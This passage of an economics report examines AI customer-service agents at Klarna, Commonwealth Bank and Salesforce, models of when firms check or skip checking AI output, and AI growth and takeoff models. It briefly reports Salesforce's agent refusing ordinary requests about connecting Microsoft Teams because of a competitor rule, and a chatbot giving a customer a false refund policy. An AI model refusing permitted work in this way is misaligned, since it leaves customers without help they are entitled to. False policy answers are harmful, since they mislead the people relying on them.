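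This case is better evidence of bad staff planning than of hallucination or prompt sensitivity, because the bank would have been short of staff even if the bot had answered every call correctly.

### Salesforce's smaller support team

Salesforce sells customer management software, including an AI agent called Agentforce. It put Agentforce on its own help site in October 2024, so its support desk also serves as an advertisement for the product. The table shows how its published results changed, based on Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* (2025), an interview with its executives in VentureBeat, and later statements by Salesforce (2026).

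| Date | Conversations so far | Resolved by the agent | Passed to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Over 500,000 | Over 84% | 4% |
| July 2025 | Over 1 million | 84% | About 5% |
| About a year after launch | 2.6 million | 63% | Not stated |
| Latest, undated | Over 5 million | Over 63% | Not stated |

The fall from 84% to 63% doesn't necessarily mean the agent got worse. Salesforce has since added languages and a telephone line, which may have brought harder questions. It may also have changed what it counts as resolved.

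The agent also resolved many questions that staff would probably never have received. In the nine months to July 2025, it resolved about 840,000 questions. Staff receive around two million support requests a year, or about 1.5 million in nine months. If every resolved question had saved staff a request, their workload would have been more than a third lower than without the agent. Salesforce reported a drop of only 5%. Growth in the number of customers may have hidden some of the saving, but most people who used the agent would probably have searched the help pages otherwise.

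In September 2025 Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had cut the support team from 9,000 people to about 5,000. TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs* quotes the company's explanation that support cases had declined and it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. But a 5% drop in cases would account for only about 450 of the 9,000 jobs, which is close to the 500 engineers Salesforce said in July it had moved to other work.

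The other 3,500 or so are hard to account for. Salesforce says that the team shrank through departures and moves to other jobs. Even if 1,000 people moved, the remaining 3,000 would be a third of the original team, which is a lot to leave voluntarily in under a year. Cases may have fallen much further after July, or Benioff may have been counting from an earlier date. Salesforce may also have had too many staff to begin with. It cut about 8,000 jobs in 2023, and Benioff admitted then that it had hired too many people (IBTimes UK, *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington*, 2026).

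The reduction seems to have lasted. In May 2026 Salesforce said that the agent had handled 4 million inquiries, twice as many as its human agents (Fisher, 2026, *Salesforce’s AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams*). The 133 jobs that Salesforce cut that August included technical support engineers, though the official notices didn't give a reason or mention AI. Of the three firms, Salesforce has the strongest claim to have replaced support staff permanently, but its figures don't show how many of the 4,000 jobs the agent replaced.

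### Passing customers to a person

At first Agentforce passed only 1% of conversations to staff, and Salesforce's managers celebrated. When they read the conversations, they found frustrated customers asking for a person while the agent kept trying to help. Salesforce made it easier to reach staff, the share rose to about 5%, and satisfaction improved. A low rate of *escalation* (passing a conversation from software to a person) can therefore be a sign that customers are stuck.

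Escalating requests to clerks adds little cost if it stays rare. In the invented refund example, an agent costs $0.50 per request and a clerk costs $5. Sending 5% of requests on to a clerk raises the average cost to $0.75, and sending 30% raises it to $2.00, before counting any errors. The escalation rate has a much larger effect on the number of staff needed. If the rate rises from 5% to 10%, perhaps because a product fails and customers have unusual questions, the average cost rises by a third, to $1.00, but the clerks get twice as many cases.

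The requests that still reach clerks also tend to take longer. Suppose 60% of a firm's requests take a clerk four minutes and the other 40% take 15. An agent that handles all the short requests saves only 29% of the clerks' time. A firm that cuts 60% of its clerks because the agent handles 60% of requests will be badly understaffed.

Escalation protects customers only if someone or something recognises that a case needs a person. Customers can do this when the agent is obviously failing. A firm can also choose in advance which topics go to staff, as Salesforce did when it told its agent to pass on questions about contract renewals. That works however confident the model is, provided it recognises the topic. Relying on the model's confidence to trigger escalation is riskier, because agents in the Princeton study often couldn't distinguish their likely failures from their successes.

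### When the customer believes a false answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The answer was plausible, so he had no reason to ask for a human agent, and he learned it was false only when the airline refused his claim. A firm that tracks resolved conversations might well have counted his as a success.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that the passenger did not have to check one part of its website against another. It awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. A small-claims decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but other firms that try to blame their software could lose for the same reasons.

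Accuracy scores don't measure this kind of cost because they count every error equally. Suppose two chatbots each answer 990 of 1,000 questions correctly. One gets ten questions about opening hours wrong, which costs the firm almost nothing. The other tells ten customers they have a right to a refund that doesn't exist, and one of them wins a claim for $650. Both chatbots are 99% accurate, but the second one's errors cost an average of $0.65 per conversation, more than the $0.50 it costs to run in the refund example. Legal fees and staff time would add to this.

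A firm can limit such losses by having people check answers that promise money or by having the software show the written policy instead of describing it.

### Separating the model's faults from the firm's

A better model might not have prevented some of Salesforce's failures. The company had told its agent not to discuss a list of competitors that included Microsoft. The agent followed this badly written instruction and refused to help customers who asked how to connect Microsoft Teams to Salesforce. Salesforce replaced the list with an instruction to act in the company's best interest, which fixed the problem but leaves more to the model's judgement.

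Salesforce's help site also had many overlapping articles on subjects such as resetting a password, and the agent struggled to find the right one. The company deleted outdated articles and merged others. A new employee searching the same site could have made the same mistakes.

Other problems do come from the models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* reports that Sanjna Parulekar, a Salesforce marketing executive, said the company had trusted language models more a year earlier. She blamed their randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. Agents also lost track of their task when users asked distracting questions. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, denied a loss of trust but told Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare.

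Salesforce's answer is Agent Script, a feature in which the model talks to the customer and ordinary software carries out the steps that have to be exact. For a refund, the model would identify the order and the reason, and a fixed rule would decide whether the customer qualifies. "Can I get a refund?" and "I'd like my money back" would then lead to the same decision, as long as the model extracted the same details from both. Wording could still affect how the model reads the request, but not the refund policy. Someone has to write the rules, and a person still has to handle cases that don't fit them.

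Ordinary cost cutting is harder to identify from outside, because a firm that wants fewer staff can present almost any job cut as progress in AI. The Finance Sector Union accused Commonwealth Bank of using AI "as a cover for slashing secure jobs", according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The bank's poor estimate is consistent with both that accusation and an honest mistake.

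### Which cases reach the news

These three firms are not a representative sample. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public when it promoted its assistant, and Salesforce wants other companies to buy Agentforce. The Commonwealth Bank reversal became news partly because a union fought the cuts and publicised its win. A firm without a union could quietly rehire a few clerks, and a firm whose chatbot works well may prefer not to publicise the jobs it has cut.

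Retellings distort these cases further. In an account of its own workforce, Salesforce says that Klarna made headlines in 2023 for replacing 700 employees with AI and hired people again less than a year later. Klarna actually announced in February 2024 that its assistant was doing work equivalent to that of 700 employees. It began hiring people again about 15 months later and kept the assistant. Salesforce's version sharpens the contrast with its own policy of moving staff to new jobs.

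Outside assessments may not be independent. Salesforce cites a study that ranked its help service first, but it commissioned that study from the research firm Futurum. A better test would randomly assign similar customers to the AI agent or to staff and follow both groups for several weeks. Researchers could then count how many contacted the company again through any channel, how many gave up, and how many accepted a false answer without noticing.

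## When a firm gains by letting AI steps run unchecked

Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Salesforce all had to decide which parts of a customer's request software could handle without a person checking the result. In one economic model of this decision, a firm can save time by leaving even an unreliable step unchecked if a person can quickly tell whether the finished work is right.

### One weak step

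In some kinds of work, one bad step ruins the whole product. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The quality q of a task is the average share of the product's value that survives it, and a firm's output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

output ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

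If four of five tasks are done at 95% quality and the fifth at 50%, the product keeps only 41% of its value. Improving a weak task is also worth more when the others are done well. Raising the fifth task to 95% adds 37 percentage points, but it would add only 3 if the other four were at 50%.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker who divides her time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, she can spend longer on the rest and do them better. aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the algebra. A worker with h hours, n tasks and productivity a does each task with quality ah/n. If machines do k of the tasks with quality θ, output rises when:

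θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k) > (ah/n)^n

If a machine takes over one of a worker's four tasks, it needs only 42% of her original quality, because she now has a third more time for each of the other three. Partial automation can therefore make her more valuable to the firm.

This assumes that a third more time makes a task a third better, which is unrealistic for refunds. A clerk who gets each of four steps right 98% of the time completes 92% of requests correctly. Even if the extra time made her perfect on the three steps she kept, the machine would have to get the fourth right more than 92% of the time to improve the overall result.

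Kremer also considers work done in stages, where someone can catch a mistake before the next stage begins. In his example, Rembrandt's assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt adds the face and hands only if their work is acceptable. Checking their work first keeps Rembrandt from wasting time on a spoiled canvas.

### Checking only the end of a chain

When software does the later stages, there is less to waste. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that can have AI do several steps in a row before anyone looks. Each step has three numbers:

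- t^M is the time a person needs to do the step by hand.
- t^A is the time a person needs to prompt the AI and check one attempt.
- q is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

If a person checks a step on its own and has the AI retry until it succeeds, the AI needs 1/q attempts on average. The expected human time is therefore t^A/q. In a *chain*, the AI does several consecutive steps and the person checks only the last one. If any step fails, the AI repeats the whole chain, so the expected human time is:

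t^A of the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qᵣ)

The table shows the paper's main example. Its steps are abstract, so the descriptions and the use of minutes are invented.

| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Cheapest way to do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's file | 25 min | 25 min | 95% | By hand, 25 min |
| Apply a complicated refund rule | 6 min | 3.5 min | 30% | By hand, 6 min |
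| Write the reply | 8 min | 4 min | 90% | AI with a check, 4.4 min |

Doing each step in whichever way takes the least human time requires 35.4 minutes in total. Chaining all three takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes, because the AI needs about 3.9 attempts on average and a person spends only four minutes checking each reply.

The clerk applies the refund rule faster by hand (6 minutes) than with the AI (11.7 minutes). But if she applies it herself, she also has to read the file or check the AI's reading of it, and either takes at least 25 minutes. Letting the AI apply the rule removes that work, even though this is the step the AI is worst at. If the file weren't part of the task, chaining the rule and the reply would take 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for doing them separately.

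The saving depends on whether a four-minute look at the reply can reveal a mistake in reading the file, which takes 25 minutes to check. This is possible in some work, such as accounting, where an accountant can quickly see that two totals don't match even if finding the cause takes hours. But a refund reply can look reasonable even when the AI has misread the purchase date. If catching such mistakes in the final check took more than about nine minutes, the chain would take longer than the 35.4 minutes of work it replaces.

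Demirer and colleagues note that they could include checking time for every step in the chain. They say chaining would still save time as long as checking an added step took less time than doing that step alone. In the example, however, the clerk would have to check nearly four attempts per request, so about five extra minutes per attempt would cancel the saving.

### The order of steps and the threshold for better AI

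Whether steps are worth automating can depend on their order. In another example from the paper, two steps are hard for the AI and two are fairly easy. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand, and the AI succeeds 30% of the time. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand or 6 to check, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. If each step is checked separately, even an easy one takes 8.6 minutes on average with AI, so a person should do it.

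If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, the AI can do both before a single check. Those steps then take 12.2 minutes instead of the 16 they take without AI, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. Many estimates of jobs' exposure to AI count the steps that AI can do, so they would give both workflows the same score.

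Improving the AI can also bring little gain until a longer chain becomes worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues show this with the rule and the reply from the earlier table. They set the AI's chance of success to α for the reply and α¹¹ for the rule, where α measures the AI's general quality.

| AI quality α | Success on the rule | Success on the reply | Cheapest arrangement | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
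| 0.40 | 0% | 40% | Both by hand | 14.0 min |
| 0.80 | 9% | 80% | Rule by hand, reply by AI | 11.0 min |
| 0.90 | 31% | 90% | Rule by hand, reply by AI | 10.4 min |
| 0.95 | 57% | 95% | Chain of both | 7.4 min |
| 0.99 | 90% | 99% | Chain of both | 4.5 min |

The AI's success on the rule more than triples between α = 0.80 and α = 0.90, but the firm gains nothing because a person still applies the rule. The firm switches to the chain at about α = 0.92 and then benefits from improvements on both steps. A company could therefore test each new model for years, see only small savings, and then reorganise the work within months.

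*Workflows and Automation* describes another way this can happen. Workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks then adds little output, and automating the rest adds more.

### What the usage data show

To test their model, Demirer and colleagues used O\*NET's lists of tasks for 872 occupations and Anthropic's data on which tasks people use Claude for. O\*NET doesn't give the order in which people do the tasks, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini put them in order. They also used 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had written down in order.

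Tasks done with AI were next to each other more often than chance would predict, but the runs were short, averaging 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 steps in the business processes. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it was. Comparing tasks within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity reduced this to 4 to 6 points, and tasks two places away then made no clear difference.

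The evidence is mixed on whether scattering AI-suitable steps discourages the use of AI. In the business processes, AI was used less in workflows where the suitable steps were more scattered, even when the share of suitable steps was the same. In the occupations, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues claimed in the abstract of an earlier version that this effect exists at the level of jobs. In the current version, they attribute the weaker result to the order of O\*NET tasks being inferred rather than recorded, which is plausible. But the business process data also have a problem, because each step gets its AI label from the most similar O\*NET task, and neighbouring steps with similar wording could easily get the same label.

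The data also can't show whether anyone leaves steps unchecked. The researchers count a task as done with AI whether the person worked alongside Claude or handed the task over. Someone who uses Claude to draft a report, checks it, and then has Claude draft the covering email would appear as a chain of two AI tasks.

### Retries that fail again

The formula for a chain assumes that every retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. When the prompt stays the same, a retry can succeed only because the AI's output varies from run to run, so retrying doesn't help with cases the AI fails every time.

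Suppose the 30% success rate on the refund rule means that the AI always gets 30% of requests right and the other 70% wrong. The clerk can't tell them apart in advance, so she has the AI try the chain once and, if it fails, uses the method that takes 35.4 minutes. Each request then takes 30.3 minutes on average, so the chain saves about 5 minutes instead of the 20 that the model predicts.

Results in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) suggest that many failures repeat. The company Leni ran its own business agent four times on the 53 easiest GAIA questions, and the agent got 43 or 44 right each time. Taking the best of three attempts at each question raised the score only to 47. If every question had the same chance of success and failures were independent, that score would have been close to 53.

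Prompt sensitivity makes repeated failures more likely, because the customer's wording stays the same on every attempt. Suppose a chain has two steps, and the AI succeeds on each 90% of the time with half of the customers' wordings and 30% of the time with the other half. A firm that knew only the average success rate per step, 60%, would expect the chain to succeed 36% of the time and to need 2.8 attempts on average.

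In fact, the chain would succeed on the first attempt 45% of the time, because both steps tend to go well for the same customers. But it would need 6.2 attempts on average. Customers with a favourable wording would need 1.2 attempts, and the others 11.1. Shared causes of failure therefore make the first attempt more likely to succeed than expected, but make retries much less effective.

Rewording the request before each retry could help. If each new wording had an even chance of being favourable, the average would fall to 2.2 attempts. But Sadrieh's experiments showed that a wording can work for most cases and still fail on a particular one.

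Retries also have drawbacks that the model leaves out. Demirer and colleagues treat the AI's own work as free because firms often pay a fixed subscription, though they say a charge for each use wouldn't change the basic forces. Even if every attempt is independent, about one request in 20 in the 15.6-minute example needs more than ten attempts, and so at least 44 minutes of checking. Some actions also can't be repeated. If the AI has already paid a refund or emailed the customer, a failed check comes too late to prevent the mistake.

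### A checker who misses mistakes

The chain model also assumes that the final check catches every error. Suppose the clerk in the three-step example catches only 80% of the bad attempts and never rejects a good one. Each attempt has about a 26% chance of being correct and about a 15% chance of being wrong but accepted. About 37% of the replies she sends would then be wrong.

The error rate is this high because each retry gives her another chance to miss a mistake. To keep errors to 2%, she would have to catch about 99.3% of bad attempts. If the chain succeeded on 90% of attempts, catching 80% of the bad ones would be nearly enough.

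The firm might well see this as an improvement, because the average time per request would fall from 15.6 minutes to 9.9. But the clerk would need fewer attempts only because she accepted wrong answers.

Dastidar gives a formula for a check after every step instead of only at the end. The step succeeds with probability p, and four further rates describe the checker:

- c is the chance of catching a real error.
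- r is the chance of fixing an error once caught.
- f is the chance of a false alarm on a correct step.
- b is the chance that a false alarm leads to a "correction" that breaks the step.

The chance that a step is right after checking is:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

An agent completes the earlier ten-step task 60% of the time if each step has a 95% chance of success. If c and r are both 0.8, f is 0.05 and b is 0.2, each step's success rate rises to 97.25%, and the agent completes the task 76% of the time.

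The same checker would do harm if the agent were better. When each step succeeds 99% of the time, the checker has few errors to fix and more correct work to damage, so it would lower success on the whole task from 90% to 87%. With these rates, checking stops being useful once each step succeeds about 98.5% of the time. A firm that upgrades its model therefore has to test the checker again.

Leni's measured catch rate was much lower than 0.8. In its test on 400 spreadsheet tasks, software recalculated each spreadsheet and a small model compared the results with the instructions. This checker caught eight of the 40 spreadsheets with errors and raised no false alarms. The system then fixed six of the eight, so the catch rate was 0.20 and the fix rate was 0.75. If these rates applied to every step of the ten-step task, success would rise only from 60% to 65%.

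The number of rescued tasks fell from six to two when the large model that had edited the spreadsheets did the comparison instead of the small checker. This fits the idea that a model judges its own mistakes poorly, but the result comes from single runs, and the two models differed in training as well as independence. Leni was also testing its own product.

A human checker can catch more errors by working harder, but further errors take increasing effort to find. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes how a quick look finds the obvious errors, while deeper checking may mean redoing a calculation or asking an expert.

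Human checkers may also lose the skill they need. In Demirer and colleagues' long-run model, a chain requires only the skill to check its last step, so a firm can redesign the job and pay less for it. But a clerk who has never applied the refund rule will probably be worse at noticing when the AI has misapplied it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model, that a firm invests less in people's ability to check when routine checks improve, so it catches fewer errors if those checks are later disrupted.

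### When to stop checking altogether

A firm can also drop the final check. The software engineer andreinfante modelled this choice for book translation in a post on the forum LessWrong. A typical book has 5,000 sentences, and a person takes 300 hours to translate it, which costs $18,000 at $60 an hour. Machine translation costs almost nothing, and reviewing the machine's version takes 100 hours, or $6,000. Each wrong sentence that reaches readers costs the firm $50 in lost business.

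If redoing a sentence costs the same as translating it by hand, $3.60, and the machine gets a share e of sentences wrong, the three options cost:

- **People only:** $18,000
- **Machine with human review:** $6,000 + $18,000 × e
- **Machine only:** $250,000 × e

Having a human review the machine's version becomes worthwhile when the machine gets at least a third of the sentences right, close to the post's figure of a little over 35%. Skipping the review becomes worthwhile when the machine gets about 97.4% right. The table shows how both thresholds change with the cost of reviewing and the cost of errors.

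| Review per book | Each published error | People only is cheapest | Machine with review is cheapest | Machine only is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $50 | Below 33% accuracy | 33% to 97.4% | Above 97.4% |
| $6,000 | $500 | Below 33% | 33% to 99.76% | Above 99.76% |
| $6,000 | $5 | Below 28% | Never | Above 28% |
| $1,500 | $50 | Below 8% | 8% to 99.4% | Above 99.4% |
| $12,000 | $50 | Below 67% | 67% to 94.8% | Above 94.8% |

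Firms keep people in the process for longer when errors are expensive or review is cheap. Cheap review remains worth paying for even when the machine makes very few mistakes. When review is expensive, a firm has reason to publish translations unchecked even if the machine is less accurate.

The row with $5 errors also shows a weakness in the model, which assumes that each error costs the same however many there are. Nobody would buy a book in which seven sentences out of ten were wrong. The post acknowledges this, and also that real translators make mistakes and miss some errors when they review. If reviewers caught only 95% of the errors, review would become worthwhile at 59% accuracy instead of 33%, but the accuracy at which it stops being worthwhile would hardly change.

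Staffing changes most abruptly at the upper threshold, 97.4%. Each book needs about 108 hours of human work just below it and none just above it, but the firm's cost is about $6,500 a book either way. A tiny improvement in the machine could therefore eliminate the remaining translation jobs while saving the firm very little. Below the threshold, employment could rise if cheaper translation led publishers to order many more books. Real books vary in difficulty, so the change would be more gradual.

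The post takes the machine's accuracy as given. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) lets the firm choose how much accuracy to pay for and finds a similar division into full, partial and no automation. Firms may stop short of full automation because the last improvements in accuracy cost more than the labour they save.

A firm also has to know whether its system's accuracy is above or below the threshold. According to *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), the number of expert evaluations this takes grows with the inverse square of the margin between the two. A translation system with 98.6% accuracy clears the 97.4% threshold by 1.2 points, while one with 98% accuracy clears it by 0.6. Confirming the smaller margin takes about four times as many evaluations.

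Such a test covers only the wordings it includes. In the refund example from the start of this report, where a missed error costs $50 and a review costs $2, dropping the review saves money once the agent's accuracy exceeds about 95%. Suppose the agent scores 96% on neatly written test requests. At that accuracy, each request would cost $2.50 unchecked and $2.88 with a reviewer.

But real customers make typos. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, the most harmful typos and spacing errors lowered every model's accuracy by at least six points. If errors in customers' messages lowered the agent's accuracy from 96% to 90%, the unchecked agent would cost $5.50 per request and the reviewed one $3.45. A firm that had dropped the review to save 38 cents per request would instead lose $2.05 per request.

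## Growth models that treat a task as either automated or not

The publisher in the translation example could use people, a machine with human review, or a machine alone. Most growth models of AI include only the first and last of these options. They represent the economy as a list of tasks, each done either by people or by machines, and forecast how fast the machines' share of the list, f, will rise. If people must keep checking the machines' work, this approach can overstate the eventual gain many times over.

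### From computing power to a share of tasks

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how long takeoff would last. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. AI progress enters as the *effective compute* of the largest training run:

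effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

If all three double, effective compute rises eightfold. Davidson's best guess is that 10³⁶ calculations with 2020 algorithms would produce AI that can do every cognitive task, and that 10³² would be enough for 20% of them. The evidence for this 10,000-fold gap is weak. It includes comparisons between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and between brains of different sizes, and Davidson considers anything from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold plausible.

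As f rises, AI does more of the research that improves chips and algorithms. The economy also grows, which pays for larger training runs. Both effects raise effective compute, which raises f further. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* models this with separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In Davidson's 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions, the median takeoff lasted about three years.

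Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses a similar link between computing and tasks. If C is effective compute, C₀ is the level at which automation starts to spread and C₁ is the level at which it is complete, then between those two levels:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(C₁/C₀)

Here f₀ is the share of tasks that machines do at the start. If C₁ is 10,000 times C₀, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start.

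Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do every task below a steadily rising threshold and none above it. In their "business as usual" scenario, some tasks always remain above the threshold, and output and wages keep rising at about the pace of the past century. In two other scenarios, the threshold passes the last task, after 20 years in one and five in the other. The economy then grows about ten times as fast, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, and wages collapse but later recover.

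### Where errors, checking and delays enter

The table shows where each of these things appears in the models' equations or definitions.

| Model | Errors | Checking by people | Delays in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Only in deciding whether AI can "readily" do a task | None once a task is automated | None |
| Korinek and Suh | None | One kind of task among many, with a fixed weight | None, apart from the assumed pace of automation |
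| GATE | None | None | Only the cost of adding chips and other capital quickly |

In *GATE*, the amount of an automated task that gets done is:

human workers + digital workers

A "digital worker" is enough computing power to do one person's work on that task. Because the two kinds of worker are added together, the task can get done with no people at all. A digital worker's output also counts in full, however much of it is wrong. If checking took 5% of the time people used to need for the work, the output of 100 digital workers would require five people, and the sum would have to become:

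the smaller of (digital workers) and (human checkers ÷ 0.05)

Epoch AI's list of the model's limitations includes scarce data, regulation and the time workers need to retrain, but not errors or checking.

The first of two reasonable defences of leaving out checking is Davidson's definition of "readily". AI can readily do a task only if organisations could make the necessary changes to their workflow within a year and would profit from doing so. A task on which AI made too many expensive mistakes wouldn't qualify. This accounts for errors when AI is adopted, but the people who did the task then move to other work, and none of them stays to check.

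The second defence is that checking is itself a task, so AI will take it over too. Korinek and Suh break work into very small tasks. They split writing prompts for an AI system into steps that include reading the output, evaluating it and deciding whether to try again, and they point out that people did all of these things long before such systems existed. But they fix the weight of each task in their model, so if machines draft a hundred times as many letters, the need for people to evaluate letters doesn't grow relative to other work.

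*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) divides complex tasks into steps, a structure that would suit checking better. In this model, automating some steps raises the demand for human work on the others, while automating all of them lowers it. Checking could be one of the steps that people still do.

Davidson's treatment of computing power also relies implicitly on checking. He notes that a developer can make up for a smaller training run by having the AI generate many answers, evaluate them and submit the best one. As with pass@k, this helps only if something can recognise the best answer. Including this option moved his best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier.

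Davidson assumes that organisations use AI as soon as it is capable enough. He then used his judgement to allow for real delays, making his personal estimates of takeoff about 30% longer. But unreliability could also make takeoff start later and look faster on his measure. If firms take longer to deploy weak AI than strong AI, the delay postpones the 20% mark more than the 100% mark.

### What a little checking does to the gain

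An invented example shows how much depends on checking. Suppose that an economy needs every task in fixed proportion, that each task takes the same amount of human time, and that AI labour is free. If machines do a share f of the tasks and each of these still needs a share c of its former human time for checking, output per worker rises by a factor of:

1 / (1 − f + f × c)

With 99% of tasks automated and no checking, people have 1% of the old work left, so each worker's output rises 100-fold. If checking the automated tasks takes 5% of the time they used to take, people have 1% plus 4.95% left, and output rises only about 17-fold. The last column adds errors, on the assumption that the checkers catch every mistake and people redo 5% of the machines' work by hand.

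| Tasks automated | No checking | Checking takes 1% | Checking takes 5% | Checking takes 5%, and people redo 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0× | 2.0× | 1.9× | 1.8× |
| 90% | 10× | 9.2× | 6.9× | 5.3× |
| 99% | 100× | 50× | 17× | 9.2× |
| 100% | No limit | 100× | 20× | 10× |

When machines do half of the tasks, people spend nearly all their time on the other half and little on checking the machines' work. Near full automation, they spend most of their time checking. Leaving checking out of a growth model therefore causes a small error in a forecast for the next few years but a very large one in a forecast of takeoff.

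Five per cent may be optimistic for current AI. GDPval's graders took more than a quarter as long to assess a piece of work as the professionals had taken to produce it. If checking took a quarter of the former time on every task, output per worker could never rise more than fourfold. But a firm could check only a sample, or stop checking where errors do little harm, and better models should lower the share of work that needs careful checking.

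Machines that did 94% of tasks and needed no checking would give the same 17-fold result. A modeller could therefore represent checking by lowering f, as long as f never reached 100%. But f does reach 100% in the Full Takeoff Model and in Korinek and Suh's two scenarios of full automation. GATE has an optional setting in which investors fear that automation will stall, but Epoch AI still assumes that automation eventually becomes complete.

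### When one task can make up for another

Fixed proportions are a strict assumption. A shop with unlimited free AI might send customers much more detailed letters and so need fewer phone calls from clerks. Economists describe this with a *constant elasticity of substitution* function, in which a parameter ρ sets how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When ρ is negative, the tasks are complements, and a very negative ρ means nearly fixed proportions. With unlimited AI labour and no checking, Davidson's formula for the largest possible gain is:

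1 / (1 − f)^(1 − 1/ρ)

His best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 75% of tasks then raises output up to 64-fold, compared with fourfold under fixed proportions. Automating 99% raises it up to a million-fold, compared with 100-fold under fixed proportions.

Checking removes almost all of that difference. With 99% of tasks automated, 5% checking time and the same ρ, the gain is 19-fold instead of 17-fold. More AI work can make up for scarce human work only if the AI work uses hardly any human time. Every task still takes at least a twentieth of its former time, so the gain can't exceed 20-fold, however easily one task replaces another.

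### Wasted output and human time

Errors that merely waste some of the machines' output do much less damage to growth than errors that keep people busy. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, explains why Korinek and Suh's economy settles at 18% annual growth once automation is complete. Each unit of capital produces 0.50 units of output a year. From this they subtract 0.10 for wear and 0.04 for people's impatience to consume, then divide by 2, which reflects how much people dislike uneven consumption over time:

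(0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 18%

If a tenth of the output were worthless and the machines could discard it themselves, 0.50 would fall to 0.45 and growth would be 15.5%. The economy would still grow very fast, because machines could keep producing more machines without more people.

Latham-Proença lets users of his calculator set a ceiling on automation below 100%. His reasons for a lower ceiling include tasks that machines can't do, deployment that isn't profitable, regulation, and customers who prefer a person. He says he has no useful estimate of the ceiling. With a ceiling of 75%, growth reaches 12.1% a year, and with 50% it reaches 7.7%.

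If permanent checking held the ceiling at 95%, his formula, which interpolates between today's rate and 18%, would still give growth of 16.7%. But the standard calculation covers only 25 years, and growth couldn't continue at that rate indefinitely. In the production function behind the calculation, extra machines add less and less as long as people still do some of the necessary work.

### A model with a cost of checking

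Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put checking at the centre of their model. They give each task two costs:

- **Cost to automate:** i/K, where i is the task's difficulty, from 0 to 1, and K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge.
- **Cost to verify:** w × t/S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time before the truth about the result comes out, and S is the expert's experience.

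An agent takes over a task when the cost to automate it falls below the wage. People can check the result when the cost to verify it is below a budget B, the most that anyone will pay for checking. The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. More computing power lowers the cost to automate but not the cost to verify, because adding chips doesn't give people more time or experience.

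Suppose agents are cheaper than people on 80 tasks out of 100, and people can afford to check 30 of those 80. If agents do 1,000 units of work spread evenly over the 80 tasks, 375 units are verifiable. Catalini and colleagues count only those as productive. To calculate the harm, they multiply the other 625 by the degree to which the agents' behaviour departs from what people intended. If that is 10%, the harm is 62.5 units.

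Firms may still use agents on the other 50 tasks, because the firms keep the savings while other people bear part of the harm. This happens with invented legal citations. The person who files them saves time, but judges and opposing lawyers have to spend time finding the mistakes.

The authors also expect checking to become more expensive as automation spreads, through what they call the "missing junior loop". In their model, people gain experience by doing routine work or practising on simulations, and lose it at a constant rate. If automation halves the time juniors spend on routine work and nothing replaces it, the stock of experience eventually halves. The cost to verify then doubles if wages stay the same.

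### Testing the assumptions

The cost to verify doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong, so an agent that fails on 40% of refunds costs as much to check as one that fails on 1%. That may be right for checking a single answer, but the more reliable agent leaves much less to redo, and a firm can get by with checking a sample of that agent's work.

In Catalini and colleagues' formula, the cost depends instead on how long the truth takes to emerge. This suits an investment whose result nobody knows for years, but it suits refunds and legal research badly. A wrong answer like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave may be discovered only after the customer has travelled, yet checking it against the written policy takes minutes. Catalini and colleagues argue that the delay matters because someone is liable for the error until it is discovered. That liability is a real cost, but it should rise with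 the error rate, which their formula leaves out.

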